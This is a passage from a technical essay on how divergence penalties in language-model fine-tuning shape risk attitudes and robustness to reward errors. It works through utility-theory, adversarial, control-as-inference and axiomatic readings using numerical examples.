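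Under chi-squared, the opponent's version is nearly a textbook formula, mean minus variance/(2β). In the example this formula gives −0.148, but if the rare answer's reward fell from 3 to 0.92, it would give −0.127, so lowering a reward would raise the value. This happens because the formula implicitly gives the rare answer a probability of −2%. Černý and colleagues use the corrected measure, *monotone mean–variance utility*, which doesn't allow negative probabilities. It gives −0.127 for the original gamble and doesn't rise when a reward falls. The flat stretch of the chi-squared utility in the table makes the same correction for a policy that maximizes.

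Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also cite the result that, of two variational preferences with the same unbounded utility function, one is more averse to uncertainty than the other exactly when its penalty is nowhere higher. For a maximizing policy the result is mirrored, and a lower penalty means more risk seeking. Lowering β reduces the penalty on every change to the policy, so it always makes the valuation more risk-seeking. Changing α lowers the penalty on some changes and raises it on others. Forward KL penalizes a partial shift towards a good answer less than reverse KL does, but its penalty for abandoning all the other answers is infinite, so neither divergence is more risk-seeking than the other across all gambles.

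### How risk seeking varies with reward

The Arrow–Pratt coefficient gives a finer description, reward by reward. Since U′ = t, the ratio U″/U′ is the slope of ln t, which for the α-family is t^(1−α)/β. The optimum also satisfies t^(α−1) = 1 + (α − 1)(r − λ)/β. Putting these together gives

**−U″/U′ = −1 / (β + (α − 1)(r − λ)).**

The denominator is positive for any answer that keeps some probability, so the coefficient is negative for every α. Every member of the family is risk-seeking in this sense, and at r = λ they all have the same coefficient, −1/β.

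For reverse KL the second term in the denominator vanishes. The coefficient is then −1/β at every reward, which makes the utility exponential and gives the value a closed form:

V = β ln E[e^(r/β)].

This is the certainty equivalent of a person with constant absolute risk aversion k = −1/β. A larger penalty strength β brings the valuation closer to risk neutrality. The sign is easy to get wrong because work on risk-sensitive reinforcement learning often uses β for the risk-aversion coefficient itself. In *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026), for example, a positive β means risk aversion and a negative one means risk seeking. *InFlow* (2026), a paper about seasonal energy storage, calls the identity behind the closed form the Donsker–Varadhan or Gibbs formula.

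For other values of α, the size of the coefficient varies with reward, and its reciprocal, which economists call risk tolerance, is linear in r. Exponential, logarithmic, power and quadratic utilities all have this property, and all appear in the α-family in convex form. As reward rises, risk seeking grows stronger if α is below 1 and weaker if α is above 1. *f-Betas and Portfolio Optimization with f-Divergence induced Risk Measures* (2023) draws a similar distinction for investors, for whom the divergence determines the shape of risk aversion and a separate coefficient determines its strength.

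Under a reverse KL penalty, the transformed reward r̃ = β ln t reproduces another divergence's policy. The slope of r̃ is β times the Arrow–Pratt coefficient with its sign reversed. Under chi-squared, r̃ is concave in r, which means only that risk seeking weakens as rewards rise. This concavity does not imply risk aversion, because U remains convex.

### The first difference is in the attitude to skew

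When β is large compared with the spread of rewards, the divergences give nearly the same policy, and one can ask where their valuations first part ways. The answer comes from expanding f* around zero. For the α-family,

f*(s) = s + s²/2 + (2 − α) s³/6 + …

The first two terms are the same for every α. Substitute s = (r − λ)/β into the formula for V. The minimizing λ differs from the average reward only by an amount of order 1/β, and because λ sits at a minimum, ignoring that difference affects V only at order 1/β³. This leaves

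**V ≈ mean + variance/(2β) + (2 − α) × (third central moment)/(6β²),**

where all three moments are those of the reward under π0. The third central moment, E[(r − r̄)³], measures skew. It is positive when the gamble has a long upper tail and negative when it has a long lower one.

To this order, every divergence gives variance the same positive weight, but the weight on a long upper tail varies with the coefficient 2 − α, which is 2 for forward KL, 1.5 for Hellinger, 1 for reverse KL and 0 for chi-squared. When α is above 2, the coefficient is negative, so a long upper tail would lower a gamble's value.

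Two gambles, each with mean 0 and variance 1, separate the effects. In the *long shot*, one answer in ten earns 3 and the rest earn −⅓. In the *rare disaster*, one answer in ten earns −3 and the rest earn ⅓. The exact values at β = 5 follow.

| Divergence | Long shot | Rare disaster |
|---|---|---|
| forward KL | 0.151 | 0.074 |
| Hellinger | 0.133 | 0.078 |
| reverse KL | 0.119 | 0.084 |
| chi-squared | 0.100 | 0.100 |

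Under forward KL, the long shot is worth twice as much as the rare disaster, while under chi-squared they are worth the same. The divergences also rank differently in the two columns, as they must if none is more risk-seeking than another for every gamble. A reference model that is occasionally brilliant is a better starting point under a low α, and one that is reliably decent but occasionally terrible is a better starting point under a high α, because removing the terrible answers incurs a smaller penalty when α is high.

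The approximation is decent here, giving 0.136 for forward KL's long shot, but it can fail badly when rewards have heavy tails. Hamm and colleagues used a quartic utility, whose shape corresponds to α = 4/3, to compute optimized certainty equivalents for two symmetric gambles with the same mean and variance. The value was −1.65 for a normally distributed gamble and −5.93 for one with a Student t-distribution, which has heavier tails. Since neither gamble has any skew, the whole difference comes from parts of the distribution that the three-term formula leaves out.

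### Free energy and the value of choosing

A second derivation of β ln E[e^(r/β)] casts doubt on whether "risk-seeking" is the best description of it. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, begin with a gas molecule that moves freely in a box. Pushing it into a fraction p of the volume takes work proportional to −ln p. They treat a decision as the same kind of process, narrowing a broad range of possible actions to a few. They assume that the cost of a decision depends only on the probability of the result, that the costs of successive steps add up, and that less probable results cost more. Only a multiple of −ln p satisfies all three conditions.

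Ortega and Braun derive a decision-maker who shifts from habitual probabilities p0 to new ones p, maximizing expected utility minus a KL penalty. This is the standard fine-tuning objective with p0 as the reference policy. The best attainable value is a difference in *free energy*, which in physics is the part of a system's energy that can do useful work. They interpret it as a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that is worth as much as the uncertain situation. Their parameter is 1/β in the notation used here. As it goes to plus infinity, the value becomes the highest available utility. At zero it is the plain average, and at minus infinity it is the lowest utility. They use positive values for a decision-maker's own actions and negative ones for a pessimist who expects bad outcomes from the environment.

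On this reading, the excess of V over the average reward (0.19 in the example) measures the benefit of being able to choose, minus the effort of choosing. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes a procedure that gives this effort a concrete meaning. The agent draws candidates at random from its prior and accepts each one with a probability that rises with its utility. If that probability is e^((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward, the accepted answers follow the reverse KL optimum exactly. In the example with β = 1, the agent always accepts the rare answer, accepts the ordinary one 5% of the time and the bad one 2% of the time, and needs about 18 draws on average to accept an answer. With β = 10 it needs fewer than 1.4, but the accepted answers are hardly better than the reference model's.

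For the same average reward, a fine-tuning objective is higher when the reference model's rewards are more spread out, because training can then select the outputs with higher rewards. Similarly, an employer who can interview many applicants before hiring one prefers a varied pool to a uniform one with the same average ability, whether or not the employer likes gambling. The same mathematics describes a risk-seeker and a selective searcher, but selective search is closer to what happens in fine-tuning.

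### Is choosing a divergence choosing a utility function?

For a single prompt, a reverse KL penalty amounts to a utility function over reward in the strict sense. The utility is exponential with coefficient −1/β, and neither its form nor its coefficient depends on which answers are available or on their rewards.

For every other member of the α-family, the Arrow–Pratt coefficient contains λ, which depends on all the rewards for the prompt. In the example, the coefficient at a reward of 0 is −0.33 under forward KL with β = 1. If the rare answer earned 1 instead of 3, this coefficient would be −0.93, even though the answers that earn 0 are unchanged. The same change would move the coefficient only from −0.94 to −0.93 under chi-squared, and would leave it at −1 under reverse KL. So a developer who switches to forward KL selects a family of utility functions (here, logarithmic ones), and which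 one applies depends on the prompt.

This is unavoidable because V is what Černý and colleagues call "cash-invariant". Adding 5 to every reward adds 5 to every policy's score and therefore to V. Among ordinary certainty equivalents, only those of linear and exponential utilities behave this way. Someone with a logarithmic utility, for example, changes their attitude to a gamble when they become richer. The minimum over λ restores the invariance by shifting the utility function along with the rewards. Belousov and Peters notice a consequence of this, which is that λ equals the value of the whole problem only under reverse KL among the divergences in the family. In the example, λ is 2.01 under forward KL, while V is 0.94.

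Because the utility function slides, the valuations can violate a rule that holds for every fixed utility function. If a person prefers one gamble to another, they should still prefer it after both are diluted with the same chance of getting nothing. Suppose the penalty is chi-squared with β = 1, and compare two reference models. Half of the first model's answers have reward 1 and half have reward 0, so V is 0.5 + 0.25/2 = 0.625. All of the second model's answers have reward 0.62, so V is 0.62, which is slightly lower. Now dilute both by replacing each model's answer with one of reward 0 half of the time. The first model then gives reward 1 with probability ¼, so its V is 0.344. The second gives reward 0.62 with probability ½, so its V is 0.358, which is now higher. No fixed utility function can produce this reversal, because dilution would halve both expected utilities (measured from the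 utility of 0) and preserve their order.

A more basic limit, which also applies to reverse KL, is that U applies to the gamble over the reference policy's rewards, while the objective remains risk-neutral about the fine-tuned policy's own rewards. A developer who is especially averse to very bad answers in deployment cannot build that aversion into the model by choosing an Arrow–Pratt coefficient, because every coefficient in the family has the same sign. The direct way to express that aversion is to change the reward, for instance by scoring a very bad answer at −10 instead of −1.

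The claim therefore holds for the score that training can reach from a given starting model, but the duality does not establish it for how the resulting model handles risk.

### Why Belousov and Peters label the divergences the other way round

In their 2017 paper and again in *Entropic Regularization of Markov Decision Processes*, Belousov and Peters say that an α below 0 promotes risk-averse behaviour and an α above 1 promotes risk-seeking behaviour. This seems to contradict the results for policies with equal expected reward, where the policy with a low α got most of its reward from a rare answer and the one with a high α spread its reward over safer answers. Belousov and Peters' experiments show what they mean.

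In the simplest experiment, an agent chose repeatedly among 20 actions with noisy rewards. It estimated each action's value from the rewards it had seen and updated its policy every 20 steps, with a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. The penalty strength started at 1 and shrank by a fifth after each update. Belousov and Peters measured regret, the reward lost by not always taking the best action, and averaged it over 400 runs. Extreme values of α in either direction did worst. After roughly 400 steps, values between 0 and 2 did about as well as UCB, a standard algorithm for such problems. Over short horizons, the best α was slightly negative.

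They also tested three small navigation and planning tasks in which actions have delayed consequences: a chain of eight states, a walk along a cliff, and a frozen lake on which moves succeed 80% of the time. With negative α, the policy improved fastest at first because it settled quickly on the action that looked best and explored little. Policies with α between 0 and 1 later overtook it. With α above 1, results varied widely between runs, and with α = 10 some runs never found the best policy. The most reliable results came from the range between forward and reverse KL, and on the frozen lake the Hellinger divergence beat both. Each task used only ten runs per setting, so the ranking within that range is less certain than the failures at the extremes.

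The failures above α = 1 come from the exact zeros that these divergences allow. If unlucky early samples lower a good action's estimated value, the update removes the action, and the next update starts from a policy that never takes it. Since any density ratio times zero is zero, the action can't come back. With α at or below 1 there are no exact zeros, so later data can raise the action's probability again.

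In Belousov and Peters's labels, "risk" means the risk of acting irrevocably on a mistaken estimate. A policy with α above 1 relies entirely on its low estimates being right, so "risk-seeking" is a fair name for it. The comparison at equal expected reward treats the rewards as known and measures how much a policy depends on the rare high ones, and by that measure a low α is riskier. Both descriptions are accurate, but they concern opposite ends of the reward scale. A high α sharply lowers the probability of answers that seem bad, while a low α sharply raises the probability of answers that seem excellent.

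Belousov and Peters replace the reference policy after every update, which makes an elimination permanent. Developers who fine-tune a language model usually hold π0 fixed for many updates. In the exact solution, an answer with zero probability would then return as soon as its estimated reward recovered. In practice, a model learns from answers it samples, so if an answer's probability is near zero, its estimated reward may never be corrected.

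## Caution about a wrong reward

The valuation in the last section assumes that every reward is correct, but developers add the penalty largely because they doubt this. One way to understand how the penalty protects against wrong rewards is to treat training as a game. An imaginary opponent looks at the policy and alters the rewards to make it do as badly as possible, and the penalized policy is the one that does best against this opponent.

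*An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) describes this game for a single decision with a reverse KL penalty. Brekelmans and colleagues worked out which changes the opponent may make, for the whole α-family and for multi-step tasks. The derivation is short for a single prompt.

### From a penalty to an opponent

The conjugate of f* is f itself, so

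f(t) = max over s of { s·t − f*(s) }.

Write s as Δr(y)/β, multiply by β π0(y), and add up over the answers. The penalty becomes

β D(π‖π0) = max over Δr of { Σ π(y) Δr(y) − β Σ π0(y) f*(Δr(y)/β) }.

Training subtracts this penalty, and subtracting a maximum turns it into a minimum. The whole problem is therefore

**max over π, min over Δr of { Σ π(y) [r(y) − Δr(y)] + β Σ π0(y) f*(Δr(y)/β) }.**

The developer moves first and picks π. The opponent then replaces each reward r(y) with r(y) − Δr(y), so a positive Δr is a cut and a negative one is a rise. The second sum is the opponent's penalty for these changes. For reverse KL, f*(s) = e^s − 1, so the opponent's penalty is β(E[e^(Δr/β)] − 1), where E is again the average under the reference policy. This penalty grows exponentially with the size of a cut, and it is larger for cuts to answers that the reference model gives often.

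For a given policy, setting the derivative to zero gives the opponent's best move under reverse KL:

Δr(y) = β ln(π(y)/π0(y)) = β ln t.

The opponent cuts the rewards of the answers that fine-tuning has amplified and raises the others. The price of this move is β(Σ π(y) − 1), which is zero. Brekelmans and colleagues show that one can therefore drop the price and simply restrict the opponent to alterations that cost nothing or less:

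**E[e^(Δr/β)] ≤ 1.**

This condition defines the robust set. The penalized score is the minimum of the expression in curly brackets, and for any alteration in the set, the term added to the altered expected reward is zero or negative. So if the true rewards are r − Δr for some Δr in the set, the policy's true expected reward is at least the penalized score, Σ π(y) r(y) − β D. This holds for every policy, optimal or not.

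### Why every answer ends up worth the same

Under reverse KL with β = 1, the worst alteration for the optimal policy in the three-answer example is as follows.

| Answer | Reward | Density ratio t | Δr = ln t | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0 | 0.88 | −0.126 | 0.126 |
| bad | −1 | 0.32 | −1.126 | 0.126 |
| rare | 3 | 17.7 | 2.874 | 0.126 |

All three altered rewards are equal. At the optimum, β ln t = r − V, where V is the best attainable score, so subtracting Δr from r leaves V for every answer. Reinforcement learning researchers call r − V the *advantage*, the amount by which an action beats the value of the situation. Brekelmans and colleagues prove that the worst alteration equals the advantage for any α-divergence. Ortega and Lee had already found that the altered rewards are equal for reverse KL, and they recognized this result from game theory. In a Nash equilibrium,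 where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, a player who mixes several options must be indifferent between them.

Once the rewards are flat, every policy earns 0.126, including one that always gives the rare answer. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves more generally that, for any convex penalty, the penalized optimum is also an unpenalized optimum for the worst-case reward. For a single prompt, this doesn't distinguish the penalized policy from any other, because every policy is optimal when all answers have the same reward. The penalized policy has an advantage only when the opponent can respond to each policy separately. Against a policy that always gives the rare answer, the opponent can cut that answer's reward by ln 100, or 4.6, which leaves −1.6. Against the reference policy, the opponent's best move is to change nothing,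 which leaves the usual −0.06. The penalized policy's worst case is 0.126, and no policy has a better one.

The equality can fail for answers that the policy never gives. Brekelmans and colleagues give an example with two equally likely answers, rewards of 1.1 and 0.8, and a chi-squared penalty with β = 0.1. The optimal policy always gives the first answer, and their formula for the worst alteration yields rewards of 1.05 and 0.95. This exception is harmless because the policy never gives the second answer, so the opponent could raise that answer's reward to 1.05 as well and lose nothing.

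### Which errors the guarantee covers

The set excludes the error that a developer would probably think of first, in which the reward model overrates one answer and scores the others correctly. If Δr is zero for the ordinary and bad answers, the condition on the rare one becomes 0.99 + 0.01e^(Δr) ≤ 1, so the opponent can't cut its reward. More generally, because the exponential is convex, the average of Δr under π0 can't be positive, so the opponent must offset any cut by raising rewards elsewhere.

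A weaker guarantee does cover such errors. Adding a constant to all rewards doesn't change the policy, so we can shift any alteration until it fits the set and lower the guaranteed reward by the size of the shift, β ln E[e^(Δr/β)]. Suppose the rare answer is really worth 0 instead of 3. The shift is 0.175, so the guaranteed reward falls from 0.126 to −0.049. The fine-tuned policy earns −0.029, which is still better than the reference policy's −0.09 because training also made the bad answer rarer. If the rare answer is really worth −3, the guaranteed reward falls to −1.49. The fine-tuned policy earns −0.56, so the guarantee still holds. But training has made the model worse, because the reference policy would have earned −0.12.

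### What β and the divergence change

A larger β makes the condition easier to satisfy, so the set grows and every alteration that was in it stays in it. The promise shrinks at the same time. For the optimal reverse KL policy in the example:

| β | Probability of the rare answer | Worst-case cut to its reward | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81.6% | 2.20 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 17.7% | 2.87 | 0.13 |
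| 10 | 1.4% | 3.05 | −0.05 |

Brekelmans and colleagues found the same trade-off in a small grid world, where an agent earned 5 for reaching a pill and lost 1 for each step into water. The agent withstood a strong opponent when the penalty was strong, but its penalized score was lower. With a weak penalty, it behaved almost as if there were no opponent.

For the other divergences, an alteration Δr belongs to the set if no policy could score above zero with Δr as its reward and the same penalty, that is, if V(Δr) ≤ 0. The weight that V gives to skew depends on α, so the treatment of lopsided errors does too. Suppose the reward model underrates the ordinary and bad answers by 0.1 each. The next table shows, for β = 1, how far it can overrate the rare answer before the guarantee fails, and the reward that each optimal policy guarantees.

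| Divergence | Largest overrating of the rare answer | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|
| forward KL | 1.26 | 0.94 |
| Hellinger | 1.71 | 0.60 |
| reverse KL | 2.34 | 0.13 |
| chi-squared | 3.50 | 0.03 |

A low α gives a higher guarantee but tolerates less of this kind of error. The order reverses for the opposite error, so neither end of the family is more cautious overall. However badly the reward model underrates the rare answer, it may overrate the other two by at most 0.005 under chi-squared, 0.010 under reverse KL and 0.020 under Hellinger, while forward KL sets no fixed limit.

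Brekelmans and colleagues plotted the sets for two answers and a weak penalty. The set was wider than reverse KL's at α = −1 and tighter at α = 3. This ordering doesn't hold for the first error above, probably because neither of their answers was rare. The two were either equally likely under the reference policy, or one was twice as likely as the other.

### Can more regularization hurt robustness?

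Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, studied an entropy bonus, −Σ π(y) ln π(y), which is largest when a policy gives all answers equally often. They derived a robust set for this bonus and noticed, "somewhat surprisingly", that increasing the bonus makes the set smaller. This seems to contradict the β table.

An entropy bonus is a reverse KL penalty in disguise. With N possible answers,

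β × entropy = β ln N − β KL(π‖uniform),

so the two objectives differ by a constant and have the same optimal policy. Eysenbach and Levine's condition, however, is Σ e^(Δr/β) ≤ 1, without the weights of 1/N that the uniform reference policy would supply. With two or more answers, every Δr must then be negative. The set contains only rewards that are higher than the training reward for every answer, and it leaves out the training reward itself. Brekelmans and colleagues object that a useful kind of robustness should cover at least some decreases. They put the reference policy back into the condition, after which the set includes the original reward and grows with β, as one would expect.

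Both sets are mathematically correct. The entropy objective is larger than the KL objective by β ln N, so it guarantees more reward over a smaller set. The two guarantees are equivalent, because the same constant is added to the guaranteed reward and to the true rewards it requires. Suppose two answers both have reward 0 and β = 1. The entropy version guarantees at least 0.69 if, for example, both true rewards are at least 0.69, and the KL version guarantees at least 0 if both are at least 0.

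Brekelmans and colleagues' account is more useful, because a developer wants to know what happens if the reward used in training is slightly off. Even in their version, a larger β covers more errors but guarantees less reward, so "more regularization gives more robustness" is only half true. Eysenbach and Levine sensibly warn that a policy robust to everything may have to do nothing. They also advise a larger entropy bonus for a different kind of disturbance, a change in how the environment responds to actions.

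Their experiment on reward robustness is weaker evidence than it seems. Standard training and entropy-regularized training both achieved a high expected reward, but only entropy-regularized training did well on the worst-case reward. That result was close to certain in advance, because they calculated the worst case as the reward minus ln π, which is essentially what entropy-regularized training maximizes.

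### Starting from the errors instead

The argument also works in reverse, starting with a set of possible reward errors and deriving the penalty that guards against them. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) does this, and *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) extends it. In the simplest case, the Euclidean length of the reward errors (the square root of the sum of their squares) is at most a. Guarding against the worst such errors is then the same as subtracting a × √(Σ π(y)²) from the expected reward.

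This penalty contains no reference policy. In the three-answer example, for any a up to 3, the best policy under it is to give the rare answer every time, whereas the reverse KL policy gives that answer only 17.7% of the time. Even if the entire error falls on the rare answer, its true reward is still at least 0, which is the ordinary answer's reward. Caution about errors of limited size is therefore not enough to explain the reverse KL policy's lower rate, which comes from guarding against an opponent whose possible changes to the reward depend on π0.

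To recover the KL penalty, Derman and colleagues need a set of errors that changes with the policy and allows each answer's reward to fall by at most β ln t. This is an odd way to describe a reward model, because the model's errors stay the same when the policy changes. Brekelmans and colleagues use a robust set that depends only on π0 and β. It contains Derman and colleagues' intervals and leads to the same worst case, although Derman and colleagues warn that a larger set may make approximate solutions more conservative.

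### Risk seeking and caution in the same policy

How can one objective value the reference model's rewards as a risk-seeker would and also hedge against mistakes in them? The two claims are about the same number, V, and compare it with different things. In the example:

- the reference policy's expected reward is −0.06;
- V is 0.126;
- the fine-tuned policy's expected reward, if the rewards are right, is 0.502.

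V is above the first figure because training can select the better answers, and in this sense the valuation is risk-seeking. V is below the third figure by the penalty, 0.376, which on the adversarial reading is an allowance for error. The first comparison takes the rewards as correct and concerns how V would change if the reference model's rewards were more spread out, while the second holds the policy fixed and concerns how it would do if the rewards were different. The two claims are therefore compatible, and Ortega and Lee present V both as a certainty equivalent and as the value of a game against an opponent.

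### Do the permitted errors resemble real ones?

β, π0 and the divergence determine the robust set, so it isn't based on a study of reward models. Husain and colleagues' theorem gives every convex penalty an adversarial reading. If the reference policy gave the bad answer 90% of the time, a penalty for moving away from that policy would come with an equally valid guarantee. So an adversarial reading is no evidence that a penalty is wise. That depends on whether the robust set contains errors that reward models make.

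There is some reason for doubt. Under reverse KL, the opponent can cut an answer's reward by at most β ln(1/π0(y)). With β = 1, that is 4.6 for the rare answer, 2.4 for the bad one and 0.1 for the ordinary one. In a language model, the probability of an answer shrinks with every token. If an answer has 300 tokens, each with a reference probability of about 37%, the limit is 300β, even if the reward model has seen hundreds of similar answers and scores them accurately. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* raises the related objection that training still maximizes the faulty reward, so correcting the reward itself would be more direct.

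The worst alteration is at least a plausible guess about where the reward is wrong. It lowers the reward most for the answers that training has amplified most, and these answers are more likely than most to owe their high scores to an error. Rarity under π0 is also a rough sign that an answer is unfamiliar to the reward model, if the reward model learned from answers much like the reference model's. A developer who has no better information about where the reward fails might reasonably settle for this guess.

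The divergence penalty makes no use of better information about the reward when it is available. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) propose keeping a distribution of possible rewards for each answer, for instance from several reward models, and letting an opponent tilt that distribution, with a KL penalty on the tilt. Each answer's reward then becomes −b ln E[e^(−r/b)], where the expectation is over the possible rewards r and b sets the degree of pessimism. They set b equal to β for simplicity, but say that the two "play distinct roles and need not coincide". Flipping both minus signs gives an optimistic version, in which uncertainty raises the reward.

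Suppose the rare answer's reward of 3 is the average of ten reward models, of which eight give it 4 and two give it −1. With a KL penalty and the average score as the reward, the answer's share is 17.7%, the same as if all ten models had given it 3. With b = 1, the pessimistic formula lowers the reward to 0.58 and the share to 1.9%. Hahami and colleagues offer this as theory and report no training runs. The formula helps only if the spread between models reflects real uncertainty, and it can't help if all ten make the same mistake.

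Eysenbach and Levine took another approach that starts from known alternatives. They showed that for any collection of possible rewards, there is a single reward whose entropy-regularized optimum has the best worst case over the collection. This result dates back to their earlier preprint, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019). The proof uses the logarithm of the robust policy as the reward, so constructing the reward requires already knowing that policy. They therefore tested an approximation on ten small problems, each with five actions and five candidate rewards. On average, it reached 91% of the best possible worst-case reward. Optimizing each action's lowest candidate reward, which seems more cautious, reached 56%, less than the 60% reached by choosing at random.

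## Randomness the model does not choose

So far, most answers have had a single fixed reward. Many real rewards are noisy because users disagree about the same answer, a software test occasionally fails at random, or a website the model needs is down. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often. The safe answer always earns 1. The gamble earns 0 or 2 with equal odds, so it also earns 1 on average, and the model cannot change those odds.

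### No divergence reacts to the noise

With noisy rewards, the objective averages over the noise as well as over the answers:

Σ π(y) E[r(y)] − β D(π, π0).

The noise affects the objective only through the mean reward, E[r(y)]. The penalty compares π with π0, and neither distribution includes the coin toss. Since the safe answer and the gamble have the same mean reward, they get the same density ratio, and each keeps its probability of 50%. This holds for every f-divergence and every β, and it would still hold if the gamble's reward were 0 or 2,000 and the safe answer's were 1,000.

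No choice of divergence therefore makes a noisy answer more or less attractive than one that reliably earns the same mean reward, which settles the third question from the opening section. Noise can slow training because estimating the mean takes more samples, but it doesn't change the optimal policy.

### Control as inference

A popular alternative derivation of the KL-regularized policy is not neutral in this way. In *control as inference*, researchers treat the choice of an action as a problem in statistics. They imagine an event called "success", whose probability is proportional to e^(r/β), and ask which answer the model probably gave if success occurred. By Bayes' rule, the result is

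π(y) ∝ π0(y) E[e^(r(y)/β)].

If every reward is fixed, this is exactly the reverse KL optimum. For the gamble with β = 1, however, E[e^r] is (1 + e²)/2 = 4.19, compared with e = 2.72 for the safe answer. The logarithm of 4.19 is 1.43, so the gamble counts as much as a sure reward of 1.43, and its probability rises to 61%. This weighting applies a risk-seeking exponential utility to a coin flip that the model doesn't control.

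The bias arises because success is evidence about the coin as well as about the answer. If the model gave the gamble as its answer and succeeded, the chance that the coin paid 2 is e²/(1 + e²), or 88%. The inference then gives too much weight to answers that do well when the coin lands well, even though the choice of answer does not change the coin's odds.

Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which the KL-regularized policy and exact inference favor opposite actions. An agent has two actions, which the reference policy takes equally often. One leads to a reward of ¼ per step. The other has a one in 8.9 million chance of leading to a jackpot, a reward of 1 per step forever, and otherwise leads to nothing. When β is 1.25 and future rewards count for about 40 steps, the KL-regularized policy tries for the jackpot 0.04% of the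 time, and exact inference does so 99.9% of the time. Liu also proves that no method can reliably estimate exact inference's probabilities with fewer than about three million samples per action, because that is too few to tell whether the jackpot is possible.

A developer could get the risk-seeking policy by accident. Suppose a program samples many answers, observes one noisy reward for each, weights each answer by e^(r/β), and trains the model to imitate the weighted sample. The model then learns a policy proportional to π0(y) E[e^(r/β)] and gives the gamble 61% of the time, whereas reinforcement learning with a reverse KL penalty on the same rewards gives it 50% of the time. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* traces the difference to the direction of a KL divergence. Let p* be the distribution of successful episodes, including their lucky coin tosses, and let p be the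 distribution that the policy produces in the real world. Minimizing KL(p‖p*) gives the ordinary KL-regularized policy, and minimizing KL(p*‖p), as imitation does, gives the policy from exact inference. A developer who repeats the imitation, starting each round from the latest model, raises β ln E[e^(r/β)] instead of the average reward.

### Who tosses the coin

The gamble is also worth 1.43 under the ordinary KL penalty if the model's own sampling determines the outcome. Suppose the gamble is an opening sentence with two possible continuations, which earn 0 and 2 and which the reference policy writes equally often. With β = 1, training raises the probability of the better continuation to 88%, and the opening sentence is worth ln((1 + e²)/2) = 1.43. The probability of the opening sentence rises to 61%, the same as under control as inference.

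This is why the two theories agree for a model that only writes text and receives a fixed score at the end. Adding a token to a text has a certain result, namely the longer text, so all of the randomness is the model's own. They part when something else responds at random, such as a search engine, a user in a long conversation, or the software environment in which an agent works. If V is the value of the situation after the response, then the value of an action is

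- r + E[V] for the KL-regularized policy;
- r + β ln E[e^(V/β)] for exact inference.

There is no discounting here. Both combine the model's own options as β ln Σ π0 e^(Q/β), where Q is the value of each option. Hahami and colleagues remark that in RLHF the reward is uncertain but the dynamics are not, since they are deterministic when a model writes token by token. That is right for a single reply to a prompt, but not for an agent that has to react to what its tools return.

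### A separate penalty for the environment

The 2025 framework in *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* makes the attitude to outside chance a setting of its own. Besides the policy, the optimization chooses an imaginary version of the environment, and it pays a KL penalty for each departure from the true one. The penalty on the policy has strength β, as before. Call the strength of the penalty on the environment κ. (The paper works with costs instead of rewards and uses the reciprocals of both numbers.) The sign of κ determines whether the imaginary environment helps the agent or works against it. In either case, a random reward has the value

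κ ln E[e^(r/κ)].

For the gamble, with β = 1 throughout:

| κ | Attitude to outside chance | Value of the gamble | Probability of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | strongly risk-seeking | 1.93 | 72% |
| 1 | risk-seeking, as in exact inference | 1.43 | 61% |
| infinite | neutral, as in ordinary fine-tuning | 1.00 | 50% |
| −1 | risk-averse | 0.57 | 39% |
| −0.1 | strongly risk-averse | 0.07 | 28% |

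The gamble's value doesn't depend on β. A larger β would only pull the probabilities in the last column towards 50%. If the environment is deterministic, κ has no effect either, because a KL penalty is infinite for any response the real environment never gives.

Exact control as inference is the special case κ = β, which is mathematically convenient. The equation for the value becomes linear in e^(V/β), so a program can estimate the value by averaging e^(R/β) over many runs of the reference policy, where R is the total reward. Solutions to simple tasks can also be added together to solve certain harder ones. The paper finds that this combination of properties requires κ = β, which makes κ positive. A researcher who chooses this formulation for its convenience therefore also gets a policy that is risk-seeking toward the environment.

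The two settings also differ when a developer trains repeatedly, making each new policy the reference for the next round. The penalty on the policy then only limits how far each round moves it, so the effect of β fades over many rounds as the procedure improves the underlying objective. That objective is the average reward if the environment stays fixed. If κ is finite, it is the risk-sensitive value, so the effect of κ remains however many rounds are run.

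### Chance, choice and the independence axiom

Expected utility theory seems to rule out treating the model's own randomness so differently from the world's. Its *independence axiom* generalizes the dilution rule from the section on utility functions. It says that a preference between two gambles must stay the same when both are mixed with the same third one, so a lottery is worth the weighted average of its outcomes. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, points out that an entropy bonus breaks this rule. With β = 1, a policy that picks at random between two options worth 1 each has a value of 1 + ln 2, or 1.69, whereas the same lottery is worth 1 when the randomness comes from the environment.

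Pitis resolves the conflict by distinguishing *chance*, which the environment imposes, from *choice*, where the agent could have done otherwise. Independence then applies only to lotteries over fixed plans, in which the environment supplies all of the randomness. Four axioms make this precise:

1. *Expected utility.* Preferences over lotteries between fixed plans satisfy the usual axioms, including independence.
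2. *Dynamic consistency.* After the same first action, the agent prefers whichever plan has the better expected continuation.
3. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).* The odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their values ("Policy IIA"). The probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were unavailable ("Value IIA").
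4. *Monotonicity.* Better actions are more probable, and improving an option never lowers the value of having the choice.

The theorem assumes at least three actions and an agent that discounts the future and takes an ordinary average over the environment's randomness, even when its later choices are random. Given the first two axioms, the other two hold exactly when there is some β > 0 for which each action's probability is proportional to e^(Q/β) and the value of the choice is β ln Σ e^(Q/β). This value equals the policy's average Q plus β times its entropy.

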